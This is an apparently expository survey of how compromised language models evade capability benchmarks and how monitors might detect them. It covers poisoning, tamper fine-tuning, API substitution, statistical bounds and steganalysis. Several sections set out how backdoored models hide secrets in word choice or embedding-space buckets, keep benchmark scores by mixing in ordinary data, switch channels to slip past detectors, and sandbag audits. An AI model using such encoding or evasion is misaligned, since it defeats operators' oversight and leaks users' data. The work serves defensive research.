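# Detecting safety failures that leave capability metrics untouched

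## How a compromised model can keep its benchmark scores

A language model is compromised when an attacker or a fault in training has changed its safety-relevant behaviour without the operator's knowledge. It might comply with requests that the original refused, or issue a harmful command whenever a certain phrase appears in its input. It can still answer exam questions and write code as well as before. Capability benchmarks, which some researchers call utility benchmarks, measure how well a model does useful tasks, so its scores would look normal. An operator who relies on those scores has no reason to look further. Research on detection concerns what else the operator could monitor.

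### Where compromise comes from

Developers pretrain language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can try to slip in documents that teach a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor at every size. At 13 billion parameters, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The planted behaviour was mild: the models wrote gibberish after the trigger and coherent text without it. Capability scores don't reveal such a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models with 4 billion parameters averaged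 58.5% on general benchmarks, while the clean model averaged 58.3%.

An attacker who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, can fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller dataset) until it stops refusing harmful requests, without changing the pretraining data. Developers of open-weight models cannot prevent this because anyone can download the weights. Fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken refusals unintentionally.

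A customer who accesses a model over the internet may be served a different one. *API-TAIL* (2026), an audit method from TokenRhythm Technologies, targets providers that answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model while billing for the advertised one. The motive is money rather than sabotage, but the customer's safety tests of the advertised model are still poor evidence about the substitute.

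A model can be compromised by accident. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-4o had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter its users. The company believed that its training changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations of the update "generally looked good", and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

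### What an average leaves out

A benchmark score is the share of test questions that the model gets right. Suppose a compromise alters the model's behaviour on a fraction q of the questions and lowers its accuracy on those questions by d. The score then falls by q × d, which is close to zero if the compromise affects very few of the questions or barely lowers accuracy on the ones it affects.

If the failure is rare, q is tiny. If it depends on a trigger that no test question contains, q is exactly zero, and adding more questions of the same sort doesn't change that. If the failure doesn't affect whether answers are correct, d is zero even when the model behaves differently everywhere. GPT-4o's sycophancy is an example, since a model can flatter its users and still get algebra right. A model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests can also keep its scores, because exam questions don't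 call for refusals.

Safety evaluations measure behaviour more directly, but they are also averages over a sample of prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that answers safely throughout a small beta test but reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

### What tampering does to the scores

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning, and scored the resulting models for both capability and safety. It measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. For safety it used StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a grader that scores each reply from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was. From the trial runs of each attack,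 the study kept the most harmful one that left capability largely intact, meaning that the MMLU-Pro score had dropped by no more than 10% relative to the original model.

Under that rule, all 21 models had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering and 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless text. Across the models, Hossain and colleagues found that such benign fine-tuning raised harmfulness with little loss of capability.

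The 10% allowance means that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which starts at about 45% on MMLU-Pro, could drop to 40.5% and still count as having kept its abilities. The team used a subset of 560 questions, so a score near 45% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points from sampling alone. "Untouched" therefore includes losses that an operator might dismiss or attribute to noise.

Benchmark scores also hold up partly because of how the tampered version is selected. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on capability loss and took the most harmful version, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. In a further analysis, MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10% or more in 28 of 48 pairings of model and attack. So tampering often damages capability, and a capability benchmark will show the damage unless the attacker checks the score first and discards the damaged versions.

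Across those 48 pairings, the change in MMLU-Pro and the change in StrongREJECT had a rank correlation of −0.39. Hossain and colleagues describe the two as largely independent and conclude that neither kind of test can replace the other. That seems right, but models that became more harmful also tended to lose more capability, so a sudden drop in MMLU-Pro is worth investigating. Such a drop doesn't prove there was an attack, since a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to resist tampering scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before anyone attacked it.

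These results are for safeguards that work by refusal, mostly in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Preliminary runs on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached similar harmfulness scores.

### Testing a suspect model

Statisticians would treat detecting a compromised model as a test of the null hypothesis that the model is clean. The monitor computes a score from what it can observe and flags a model or output when the score passes a threshold. The test's false-positive rate is the share of clean models or outputs that it flags, and its power (or true-positive rate) is the share of compromised ones that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random compromised case above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A detector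 with a good AUROC can still miss many compromised cases at the very low false-positive rates that a monitor needs when compromise is rare and false alarms would otherwise outnumber correct flags.

*API-TAIL* required a false-positive rate of at most 10% on every honest provider, and the highest rate among the 26 it checked was 6.9%. It then simulated audits of 200 requests in which a substitute model wrote a tenth of the answers. The median power across 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions was 0.99, but for one substitute, an earlier release of the advertised model, power was zero under ordinary user settings.

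The tests a monitor can run depend on its access to the model. Black-box access provides only the outputs. Grey-box access adds the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or word fragment). White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. More access cannot make the best possible test worse, because a monitor with the weights can still run the model and use only its outputs.

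Many tests also need a trusted reference model to compare with the suspect one. Whether one exists depends largely on how the model was compromised. A customer who suspects substitution can download the advertised model if its weights are public, as the API-TAIL audit requires. A company worried about a fine-tuning run can keep the version from before it. A reference is harder to get when the pretraining data was poisoned, because the operator may never have had a clean copy.

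Even with a good reference, detection is difficult because legitimate models drift too. Their outputs shift when providers adjust the sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each token), add default instructions, or quantize the weights (store them at lower precision to save memory). The null hypothesis then covers many legitimate versions, and a threshold high enough to tolerate them all reduces the test's power. *API-TAIL* calibrated two rival tests against the same range of legitimate configurations, and neither had any power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests.

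### The limit on any test

Detection can fail because the detector is flawed or because the compromised and uncompromised models differ too little in what the monitor observes. In the second case, there is an exact limit on how well any detector can perform.

Any test flags some possible observations and passes the rest. Its false-positive rate is the probability that it flags a clean model, and its power is the probability that it flags a compromised one. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of outcomes. Power minus false-positive rate is that difference for the flagged set, so it cannot exceed the total variation distance between the clean and compromised models' observations. Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture Notes 27* present the same fact as Le Cam's lemma: if the suspect is equally likely to be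 clean or compromised, the lowest achievable error rate is half of one minus the total variation distance. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on detecting AI-written text, likewise writes that where two sources overlap, no classifier can recover information that the observation doesn't contain.

Total variation is awkward to calculate for many responses at once. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is easier. It is the average, over the outputs of one model, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to each output; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Over n independent responses the KL divergence simply multiplies by n. Pinsker's inequality, which Mohan (2019), in *Lecture 2*, proves and applies to repeated samples, connects it to total variation:

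power − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance ≤ √(n × KL / 2)

If a compromised model differs from its reference by a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats per response, and a monitor collects n = 1,000 responses, the total variation distance between the two models' sets of responses is at most √(n × KL / 2), or about 0.224. A test that flags 5% of clean models can therefore flag at most about 27% of compromised ones. This distance also limits AUROC to roughly 0.70 for any detector, by a bound that *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) showed for detectors of machine-written text.

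For example, the KL divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 50.7% of the time is about 0.0001 nats. After 1,000 tosses, the best test for detecting the biased coin at a 5% false-positive rate has a power of about 12%. This is well under the 27% ceiling, and a real test may likewise do much worse than the bound allows.

A larger sample raises the power a test can reach. To reach 95% power at a 5% false-positive rate, the total variation distance must be at least 0.9, and at 0.0001 nats per response the formula rules that out for any sample smaller than 16,200. The coin would actually need about 54,000 tosses. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that if two distributions differ at all, the total variation distance between independent samples from them approaches 1 as the samples grow, so detection becomes possible. This is true, and it helps a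 monitor with a large budget. But it assumes independent samples, and the ideal test compares two known distributions, whereas a monitor seldom knows the compromised model's distribution.

The KL divergence in the formula also depends on the prompts the monitor uses. Two models can behave almost identically on everyday questions and very differently on one input. If the monitor finds that input, a single response may be enough to tell them apart. Changing what the monitor observes also changes the limit, which is why people use token probabilities, special prompts and activations instead of just collecting more ordinary text.

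### Failures that are rare

Suppose the compromised model behaves exactly like the reference except on a fraction q of prompts, where it does something it should never do. A monitor that draws n prompts at random misses every failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Reducing that probability to 0.05, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, takes about 3/q prompts. That is about 3,000 prompts if q is one in a thousand, and about three million if q is one in a million. The monitor also has to recognise the failure when it appears.

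Comparing whole distributions doesn't solve this problem. Two such models differ by a total variation distance of at most q per response, and Mohan shows that the distance over n independent responses is at most n times as large. For a thousand prompts and a q of one in a million, the distance is at most 0.001, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate has a power of at most 5.1%, barely better than flagging models at random. Yet at the same q, a service that handles a billion requests would produce about a thousand failures.

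Jones and colleagues partly address this problem by estimating the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, rather than waiting for a failure. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries rises, and they used this trend to forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times the query volume they had tested. The method should work best when some test queries come close to causing the failure. An attacker's trigger may have no such near misses. If it is a string that nobody would type by accident, the probability of the unwanted behaviour on ordinary traffic is effectively zero until the attacker uses the trigger, and no amount of random sampling will find it.

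### What a monitor can watch instead

A monitor therefore needs evidence other than the average score. It can test the model's text for statistical traces of a hidden message, or compare the model's output distribution with that of a trusted reference. It can plant canaries, which are responses tied to a trigger, and infer from later changes in them what someone did to the model. It can also run audits that search for bad behaviour and, with white-box access, inspect weights and activations. None of these methods can detect every compromise, if only because cryptographers can build backdoors that no feasible test will find.

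Researchers disagree about how far to trust the workable signals. They dispute whether detection still works against an adversary who knows the detector and trains the compromised model to be statistically indistinguishable from a clean one. They also dispute whether laboratory results, which mostly come from finding faults that researchers planted themselves, carry over to unintended faults in deployed models.

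## The case for analysing the text: steganalysis

Suppose a company runs a language model on its own servers to summarise internal documents, some of which contain passwords. An attacker who tampered with the model earlier can't reach those servers but can read whatever the company publishes. If the tampering trained the model to encode passwords in its choice of words, the attacker can recover them from published summaries that still read as competent. Two AI agents could coordinate in the same way, by hiding instructions in ordinary messages to each other. Hiding a message so that its presence goes unnoticed is called steganography, and detecting such messages is called steganalysis.

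Steganalysis relies on the fact that a hidden message has to change something. A leaking model's choice between "big" and "large" depends on the password, unlike a clean model's. Suppose the clean model would write "big" 70% of the time, and the attacker's code uses "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. Encrypted passwords contain about as many ones as zeros, so the leaking model writes "large" about half the time instead of 30%. Over a hundred such choices, a monitor who expects about 30 uses of "large" will count about 50, and can notice the difference without knowing the code or the password.

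This argument fails if the clean model was equally likely to write either word. The attacker could then replace the model's random choice with a bit of the encrypted password without changing the word frequencies. A hidden message leaves a statistical trace only if the encoding changes the probabilities.

### When a hidden message is undetectable

Researchers usually describe the problem with two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who can write to each other only through a warden, Eve. Alice wants to send Bob an escape plan hidden in an innocent-looking letter. Eve sees one text at a time and has to decide whether it is an ordinary text, called a covertext, or a stegotext, which carries a hidden message. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents together the two standard definitions of when Alice is safe.

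Christian Cachin proposed the first in 1998. It measures security by the KL divergence between the distribution of covertexts, P_c, and the distribution of stegotexts, P_s:

KL(P_c ‖ P_s) = Σ P_c(x) × ln( P_c(x) / P_s(x) ), summed over all texts x

When the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical, and Cachin calls the system perfectly secure. Eve can then do no better than guess, however much computation she does. When the divergence is small but not zero, Pinsker's inequality limits how far the power of Eve's test can exceed its false-positive rate. In the example of "big" and "large", the divergence is about 0.08 nats per choice, so if Eve sees a single choice, the power can exceed the false-positive rate by at most about 20 percentage points.

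Hopper, Langford and von Ahn gave a computational definition in 2002. It allows Eve any test that runs in a feasible time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter such as the length of the secret key. Eve may query a machine that produces either ordinary texts or stegotexts. The system is secure if, for every such test,

| Pr[test flags the stegotext machine] − Pr[test flags the ordinary machine] |

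is negligible, which means that it eventually shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter grows. This is again power minus false-positive rate. Cachin's perfect security forces it to zero for every conceivable test, whereas the computational definition forces it close to zero only for tests that someone could run. The difference matters because practical encoders stretch a short key into a long stream of random-looking bits. A warden with unlimited time could try every key, but a real one can't.

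*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) describes one such encoder that meets these standards. Detectors fine-tuned from the language models BERT and RoBERTa did no better than guessing on its output. So steganalysis can only catch attackers whose encoding is imperfect.

Steganalysis can still be useful in many cases. The secure encoders are programs that take the model's exact token probabilities and control how it samples from them. An attacker who has altered a model's weights but doesn't run the software that serves it can't control the sampling. The model has to learn the encoding through training and apply it unaided, and it isn't guaranteed to reproduce the original probabilities.

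### Likelihood features and trained classifiers

Many detectors test whether text is less predictable than it should be. If a secret bit rules out half the vocabulary at some position, the model sometimes cannot use its most probable token. A detector can run the text through another language model and record each token's probability. The usual summary is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means the text was on average as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

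In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) built a detector mostly from features of this kind. Two small models, neither of which had written the text, scored each response. For each model, the detector recorded the mean log-probability, the perplexity, how much the log-probabilities varied across tokens and across sentences, and the share of unusually improbable tokens. It added measures of how much the two models' scores differed and two measures of meaning, then combined all 17 features using logistic regression.

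Dimgba and Williams hid messages in responses from two 7-billion-parameter models in several ways, two of which relied on word choice. In the token-rank channel, a secret key splits the eight likeliest eligible tokens at each position into two groups, and the sender picks from the group that matches the next bit, so each token carries about one bit. The synonym channel, which swaps a few words for near-equivalents, carried one to four bits per response. A third channel hid bits in invisible Unicode characters, and a simple character scan found every case.

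On 104 clean responses and an encoded version of each, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.986 for the token-rank channel and 0.725 for the synonym channel. At a threshold that flagged one of the 104 clean responses, it flagged 51 token-rank messages and one synonym message. This difference is roughly what the divergence limit implies, since changing three words in a response barely changes the distribution. But a few bits per response are still enough to leak a password over a day's traffic.

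Even the better of these results is weak for screening individual responses. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses carry token-rank messages. At this threshold, the detector would catch about 49 of them and raise about 960 false alarms, so only about one flag in twenty would be correct. At a lower threshold, it caught every token-rank message and at least 72 of the 104 synonym messages, but it also flagged 35 of the 104 clean responses.

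Other detectors are neural networks that learn their features from texts labelled as clean or message-bearing, then score new texts. Yan and colleagues reviewed 60 steganalysis methods based on neural networks. The older ones use recurrent or convolutional networks that pick up odd word sequences, and later ones mostly build on BERT, a language model from 2018. Only five are suited to large language models. One of these gives ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples and asks it whether a new sentence carries a message.

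Operators should be cautious about these classifiers because of how they are usually tested. Yan and colleagues count 43 of the 60 methods as using a set of film reviews published in 2011, 46 as using tweets from 2009 and 31 as using news articles from 2017. The clean examples are sentences from those collections. The message-bearing examples are text that a steganographic model generated after reading the opening words of the same sentences. A classifier can therefore score well by telling human writing from machine writing, without detecting any message. That doesn't help someone monitoring a language model, because the clean text is machine-written too. Dimgba and Williams avoided the problem by comparing each encoded response with a clean one from the same model.

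Classifiers also lose accuracy when the text comes from a generator, subject or encoding unlike those they trained on, and several of the 60 methods are mainly meant to reduce this loss. The AUROC of 0.986 doesn't show how large this loss would be for *STEGOGUARD-LM*, because the test responses covered new topics but came from the same two source models and used the same encodings as the training data. The experiment therefore didn't test the detector against an attacker who invents a new encoding.

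Unlike a warden judging a single letter, a monitor checking whether a model is compromised can pool many of its responses. If the detector's scores on the synonym channel followed two normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.725 would put their means about 0.85 standard deviations apart. The mean score over 30 independent responses would then separate a leaking model from a clean one with about 99% power at a 1% false-positive rate. This assumes that every response carries a message and that the monitor knows exactly what the clean model would score on the same prompts. Pooling makes any consistent difference from that baseline easier to detect, whether or not hidden messages cause it.

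### Fine-tuning shifts the text too

The main objection to steganalysis is that a model's text can change for reasons other than hidden messages. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) argue in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* that comparing distributions can't expose a model that learned through fine-tuning to leak, because all fine-tuning changes a model's text. A company that adapts a model to its house style, for example, expects the outputs to differ from the original's, so a difference alone doesn't show that the model is hiding anything.

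Their attack builds on an earlier one called TrojanStego. The attacker fine-tunes a model on prompts that contain a four-letter secret and responses that encode the secret in 32 bits, one per token. In TrojanStego, each token stood for 0 or 1 depending on whether its number in the vocabulary was even or odd. A classifier trained on examples learned that rule perfectly, so a defender with such examples could read the secret. Westphal and colleagues instead divided the vocabulary with a random plane through the model's embedding space, where each token is represented as a list of numbers. This rule is much harder to recover without knowing the plane. It was also easier to train into the models. On secrets not seen in training, the share of responses that encoded all 32 bits correctly rose from 17% to 30% for a Llama model and from 24% to 43% for a Ministral model. Both models had 8 billion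 parameters and were trained with a lightweight method called LoRA.

Fine-tuning these models for the hidden channel alone lowered their average scores on four standard benchmarks of knowledge and common sense by 9 to 33 percentage points, which an operator would surely notice. Westphal and colleagues then replaced a quarter of the training examples with ordinary instruction-following data. The average loss for the Llama model that best retained its capabilities fell from 9.1 points to 2.7, and its rate of exact encoding rose from 30% to 38%. An attacker who takes this small precaution gets a model that might pass a benchmark check, though one model that had undergone full fine-tuning still lost more than 20 points.

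The text looked normal by several measures. Apart from that same fully fine-tuned Ministral model, the leaking models kept about the same coherence between sentences as the originals. Perplexity and KL divergence rose more, but Westphal and colleagues judged them to be within the range of heavy fine-tuning, citing earlier work on training models from human preferences. It would be more convincing to compare each leaking model with one fine-tuned on the same prompts without a hidden channel. An operator who has the training data could do this, and would then treat as suspicious only the shift beyond what the legitimate data would cause.

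### Can ten bits hide in 0.026 nats?

Westphal and colleagues also argue theoretically that far more than one bit per token could hide within normal shifts. Suppose the code divides the vocabulary into n buckets, so that the choice of bucket conveys log₂ n bits. The secret determines which bucket the next token must come from. The easiest token to use is the one in that bucket with the highest probability under the original model. The theorem concerns how little the model's probabilities need to change to make this token the most likely of all.

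The cheapest way is to lower the favourites and raise the required token until they tie. If the required token was already the second likeliest, with probability p₂ behind a favourite with p₁, both end up proportional to √(p₁p₂), and the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. Before rescaling, the probabilities add up to

Z = 2√(p₁p₂) + (1 − p₁ − p₂)

and the KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/Z). With probability 1/n the favourite is already in the required bucket and nothing has to change, so the average divergence is at least (n − 1)/n times ln(1/Z).

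Westphal and colleagues give an example with p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.3, for which Z is about 0.974 and ln(1/Z) is about 0.026 nats. With 1,024 buckets, each token carries 10 bits, and the factor of 1,023/1,024 makes no practical difference. Hiding 10 bits in each token would thus cause a shift of about 0.026 nats per token, which they consider much less than ordinary fine-tuning produces.

The example assumes that the required token is always the second most likely and that the required bucket is equally likely to be any of the 1,024. These assumptions can't both be true. The second most likely token is in only one bucket, and a uniformly random secret requires that bucket on average once in 1,024 tokens. If the required token were always one of the top two, the receiver could learn at most one bit from it. Changing the buckets at every position doesn't help, because the receiver can distinguish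 1,024 messages only if they lead to 1,024 different tokens.

The minimum KL divergence is much higher once the assumptions are consistent. Suppose the top two probabilities stay at 0.5 and 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 is spread evenly over the best tokens of the other 1,022 buckets, which is the most favourable arrangement for the attacker. Each of those tokens then has a probability of about 0.0002. To make one of them the likeliest, the model has to lower the probabilities of both top tokens, and the same theorem gives a minimum of about 1.2 nats, nearly 50 times the published figure.

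The channel would be even more visible in the text than this suggests. The theorem only makes the required token tie for the highest probability. In the published example, that probability is about 40%, so a model that samples its tokens would usually send the wrong one. A model that always emits the required token would convey the message reliably, but it would then choose evenly among 1,024 buckets. It would pick one of the original model's two most likely tokens 0.2% of the time, compared with 80% for the original model. The text would be close to gibberish, and a reader would notice without using statistics.

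The perplexity bound has a related weakness. Westphal and colleagues prove that a leaking model's perplexity, measured on the original model's most likely tokens, is at least 2^((n − 1)/n). This approaches 2 as the number of buckets grows, and they infer that perplexity barely limits how much a model can hide. The bound is correct, but it describes the best case for a model that splits its probability equally between the original model's most likely token and the required token. If the original model gave the required token a probability of 0.0002, the leaking model would be about 3.9 nats from the original, so it couldn't also come near the minimum KL divergence.

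Detectors normally measure perplexity in the other direction, by scoring the suspect's text with the original model, as Westphal and colleagues did in their experiments. In the consistent version of the ten-bit example, the original model's own text has a perplexity of about 11, and the leaking model's text about 5,000.

The argument is much stronger at one bit per token, the rate they tested. The vocabulary can be split into two buckets, with the most likely token in one, the runner-up in the other, and the remaining probability shared equally. The original model then picks the first bucket 60% of the time, while a model sending random bits picks it 50% of the time. If the second model keeps the original's relative probabilities within each bucket, the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats per token and every bit arrives intact. So a shift of a few hundredths of a nat can hide a message, but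 only at about one bit per token.

When a monitor has the original model as a reference, even a divergence of a few hundredths of a nat per token adds up over a transcript. At 0.026 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits a test's power once the transcript reaches 77 tokens. After 1,000 tokens the total is 26 nats, so the text is typically about 200 billion times as probable under the model that wrote it as under the reference.

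A monitor without the key doesn't have the leaking model's probabilities, so it can't calculate that ratio, but it can use cruder tests. In the two-bucket example, the original model emits its most likely token half the time and the leaking model about 42% of the time. If every position were like this one, a monitor that checked 1,000 tokens against the reference would find the most likely token about 417 times instead of the expected 500 or so, a shortfall of more than five standard deviations.

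So a monitor with a long transcript and an exact reference can detect even a small divergence per token. The attacker is still protected, because divergence from benign fine-tuning accumulates in the same way. A thousand tokens from a model that has only learned a house style might also differ from the reference by 26 nats. The long transcript proves only that the suspect isn't the reference model, which the operator who fine-tuned it already knew. Westphal and colleagues' objection therefore holds for models with a legitimate reason to differ, but it has less force where nobody should have changed the model. They conclude that defenders should look for the secret in the model's activations, where simple probes can often read it.

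### Comparing two readers of the same message

Another way to make steganalysis work is to test what a reader could do with the text, rather than whether it looks unusual. Prisoners hide messages to escape, and a model that hides its reasoning does so because the reasoning helps it with a task. If so, the message should help a reader who can decode it more than it helps an equally able reader who can't. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference.

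They were mainly concerned with reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers. Cachin's definition needs a distribution of innocent text, and there is no agreed one for reasoning traces. Traces vary widely between models, and an auditor collecting innocent examples would first have to know which ones were innocent. Comparing two readers avoids this problem, and can in principle also reveal a perfectly secure message, which no test of the text alone could find.

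The method needs a receiver, which may be able to decode the message, and a trusted model that can't, which Anwar and colleagues call the sentinel. The auditor chooses a task with known answers and a way of scoring them, such as accuracy. Each model attempts the task with and without the message. The usable information in the message, for either model, is the improvement in its best achievable score:

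usable information = score with the message − score without it

The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the trusted model's. Dividing the gap by the receiver's usable information gives the normalised gap, which is the fraction of the message's value that only the receiver can use. This fraction can't exceed 1 if the message helps the receiver and doesn't hurt the trusted model.

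Suppose the task is a set of yes-or-no questions. The receiver answers 50% correctly without the message and 90% with it, so its usable information is 40 percentage points. The trusted model goes from 55% to 65%, a gain of 10 points. The gap between the two gains is 30 points, and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75. Comparing only the two models' scores with the message would have given a gap of 25 points, because the trusted model started 5 points higher.

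Anwar and colleagues first checked that the gap rises when they deliberately make a trace harder to read. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, general-knowledge questions and a coin-tracking puzzle. The same model, acting as receiver, then got this reasoning back in plain text. A second copy of Qwen, acting as the trusted model, got a version with a varying share of the words in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words encoded to 1 with every word encoded.

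A more realistic experiment used reinforcement learning to train models to track a coin using code words. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another could also write "East" and "West". With the four-word model as the receiver and a model without code words as the trusted reader, the normalised gap was 0.92. It fell to 0.29 when the two-word model was the trusted reader, because that model could follow much of the reasoning.

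In a third experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while writing programs that contained a backdoor, and asked each reader to find the input that triggered the backdoor. GPT-4.1's advantage over every trusted model grew with the amount of cipher training it had received.

The largest comparison of encodings used summaries of loan applications. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to encode each applicant's nationality in its summary and, separately, to read the summary and predict whether the lender accepted the application. In this artificial data, nationality determined the lender's decision, while the applicant's finances alone predicted it only about 70% of the time. When the model read the encoded summaries, it predicted the decision correctly every time with all six encodings. The trusted model had learned the same prediction task from ordinary summaries.

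| How the summary shows nationality | Trusted model's accuracy | Gap in points | Receiver's accuracy after light rewriting | After heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 48% | 52 | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 66% | 34 | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 73% | 28 | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 74% | 27 | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary, or sceptical memo with invented risks | 52% | 48 | 100% | 95% |
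| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 72% | 28 | 100% | 100% |

The gaps in the table are differences between the two models' accuracy when given the summary. They equal the steganographic gap if both models would do equally well without it. All six are clearly positive, but an unfamiliar writing style can inflate them. This partly explains why the trusted model did badly on summaries with capitalised or lower-case headings. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would cut the gap from 52 points to about 35.

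The rewriting columns are relevant to a rival test that Anthropic has used. Evaluators collect a model's reasoning traces, have another model paraphrase them, and train one copy of a base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If both copies perform equally well, the evaluators take this as evidence that the original model wasn't relying on encoded reasoning. The test only works if paraphrasing removes the code and keeps the content. In the loan experiment, light rewriting completely removed only one of the six encodings. Heavy rewriting did better, but an AI judge assessed that it damaged relevant content in 16% of summaries. In one, it changed annual expenses to monthly expenses but kept the same figure. Neither version removed the encodings that worked through meaning, which is unsurprising because a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

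### The choice of task and trusted model

The steganographic gap depends on what the auditor asks the readers to do. Anwar and colleagues showed this with Rot13, which scrambles letters but leaves numerals alone. They inserted remarks into some traces indicating that the model knew it was being evaluated, then encoded the words. The gap stayed near zero when the readers had to answer the original questions, because the numbers were still readable, but it rose steeply when they had to spot the inserted remarks.

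An auditor who tests only whether a summary helps with questions about the document could therefore miss a password in it. Anwar and colleagues suggest running a set of tasks based on known threats, as security testers do with known attacks. That seems sensible, but it gives up some of the appeal of steganalysis, which was to detect a message without knowing what it was about. The advantage is that the gap reflects how useful a message is rather than how long it is, so a single bit meaning "attack now" can produce a large gap, and a long message produces none if it doesn't help with the task.

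The choice of trusted model matters just as much. One that is weaker than the receiver may fail to follow open reasoning, and the auditor will see a gap even though nothing was hidden. A stronger one may work out the code and close the gap. Giving the trusted model more time to think about the coin-tracking traces had this effect, and it more often worked out that "Sun" meant heads. A weak trusted model can also make the gap negative. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained more from lightly encoded traces than the 14-billion-parameter receiver did, because it had more room to improve. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several trusted models of different ability. A gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code.

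The definition also leaves out signals that any capable reader can use. In another version of the loan task, the researchers trained a model to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones without mentioning nationality. The model's loan decisions reached about 90% accuracy, well above what the finances alone allowed. But an untrained model could also pick up the tone, and the gap was not positive. Anwar and colleagues count this as a correct result because the code was public, but it means the measure can fail an operator who wants to know whether a model is acting on information it shouldn't use.

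The definition uses the best score each reader could achieve, which in practice the auditor estimates by prompting. Prompting the trusted model poorly inflates the gap, and prompting the receiver poorly shrinks it. A receiver could also underperform on purpose. Anwar and colleagues reply that a model that ignored its own reasoning altogether would look suspicious, so to avoid suspicion it would have to match the trusted model's performance without knowing which trusted model the auditor was using. This makes evasion harder but not impossible.

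### When the receiver is an outsider

All of this assumes that the auditor can observe the receiver. This is easy for reasoning traces because the model that writes the trace also uses it. The auditor can give the trace to both that model and the trusted model in a sandbox and compare their answers. It is also easy for messages between two agents that the operator controls.

The leaking summariser's receiver, by contrast, is a person elsewhere who has the key, and the auditor can neither run that person's decoder nor see what they do with the password. With the Ministral model that encoded the whole four-letter secret correctly 43% of the time, the attacker recovers the secret from 43% of responses, while a reader without the key has almost no chance of guessing the right one of 456,976 possible strings. The true gap is about 43 percentage points, but the auditor cannot measure the attacker's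 recovery rate.

A model that has learned to encode a secret hasn't necessarily learned to decode it, so the compromised model may be a poor stand-in for the attacker in an audit. In the experiment with negative and positive tone, training had taught the model to write summaries according to nationality, but neither it nor the untrained model could infer nationality from them. Both had zero usable information on that task, so the gap was zero. Delay causes a similar problem even when the receiver is inside the system. If an agent stores a message and acts on it a month later, an audit that ends before then will record no effect.

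For leaks to outsiders, then, the monitor can only test the text, and these tests have difficulty with benign fine-tuning. The operator can also disrupt messages without detecting them, by having another model rewrite everything that leaves the system. When Dimgba and Williams rewrote every response, they destroyed all 104 token-rank messages and 103 of the 104 synonym messages. When they rewrote only the responses that their detector flagged at the strict threshold, they destroyed 51 token-rank messages and one synonym message. The rewriter was the same in both cases, so nearly all of the lost protection was due to messages the detector missed.

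Rewriting everything has drawbacks, as the garbled loan summaries show, and an attacker can respond by changing channels. Dimgba and Williams simulated this on 48 responses, using the looser threshold. An attacker who switched channels after each failure got 19 bits through in the final round, compared with 10 for one who never switched, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither of their word-choice channels hid information in the text's meaning. If an attacker encoded a message through the choice of facts in a summary, or through how favourably it presents them, much of the message would probably survive any rewriting that keeps the summary accurate.

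## The case for comparing output distributions with a trusted reference

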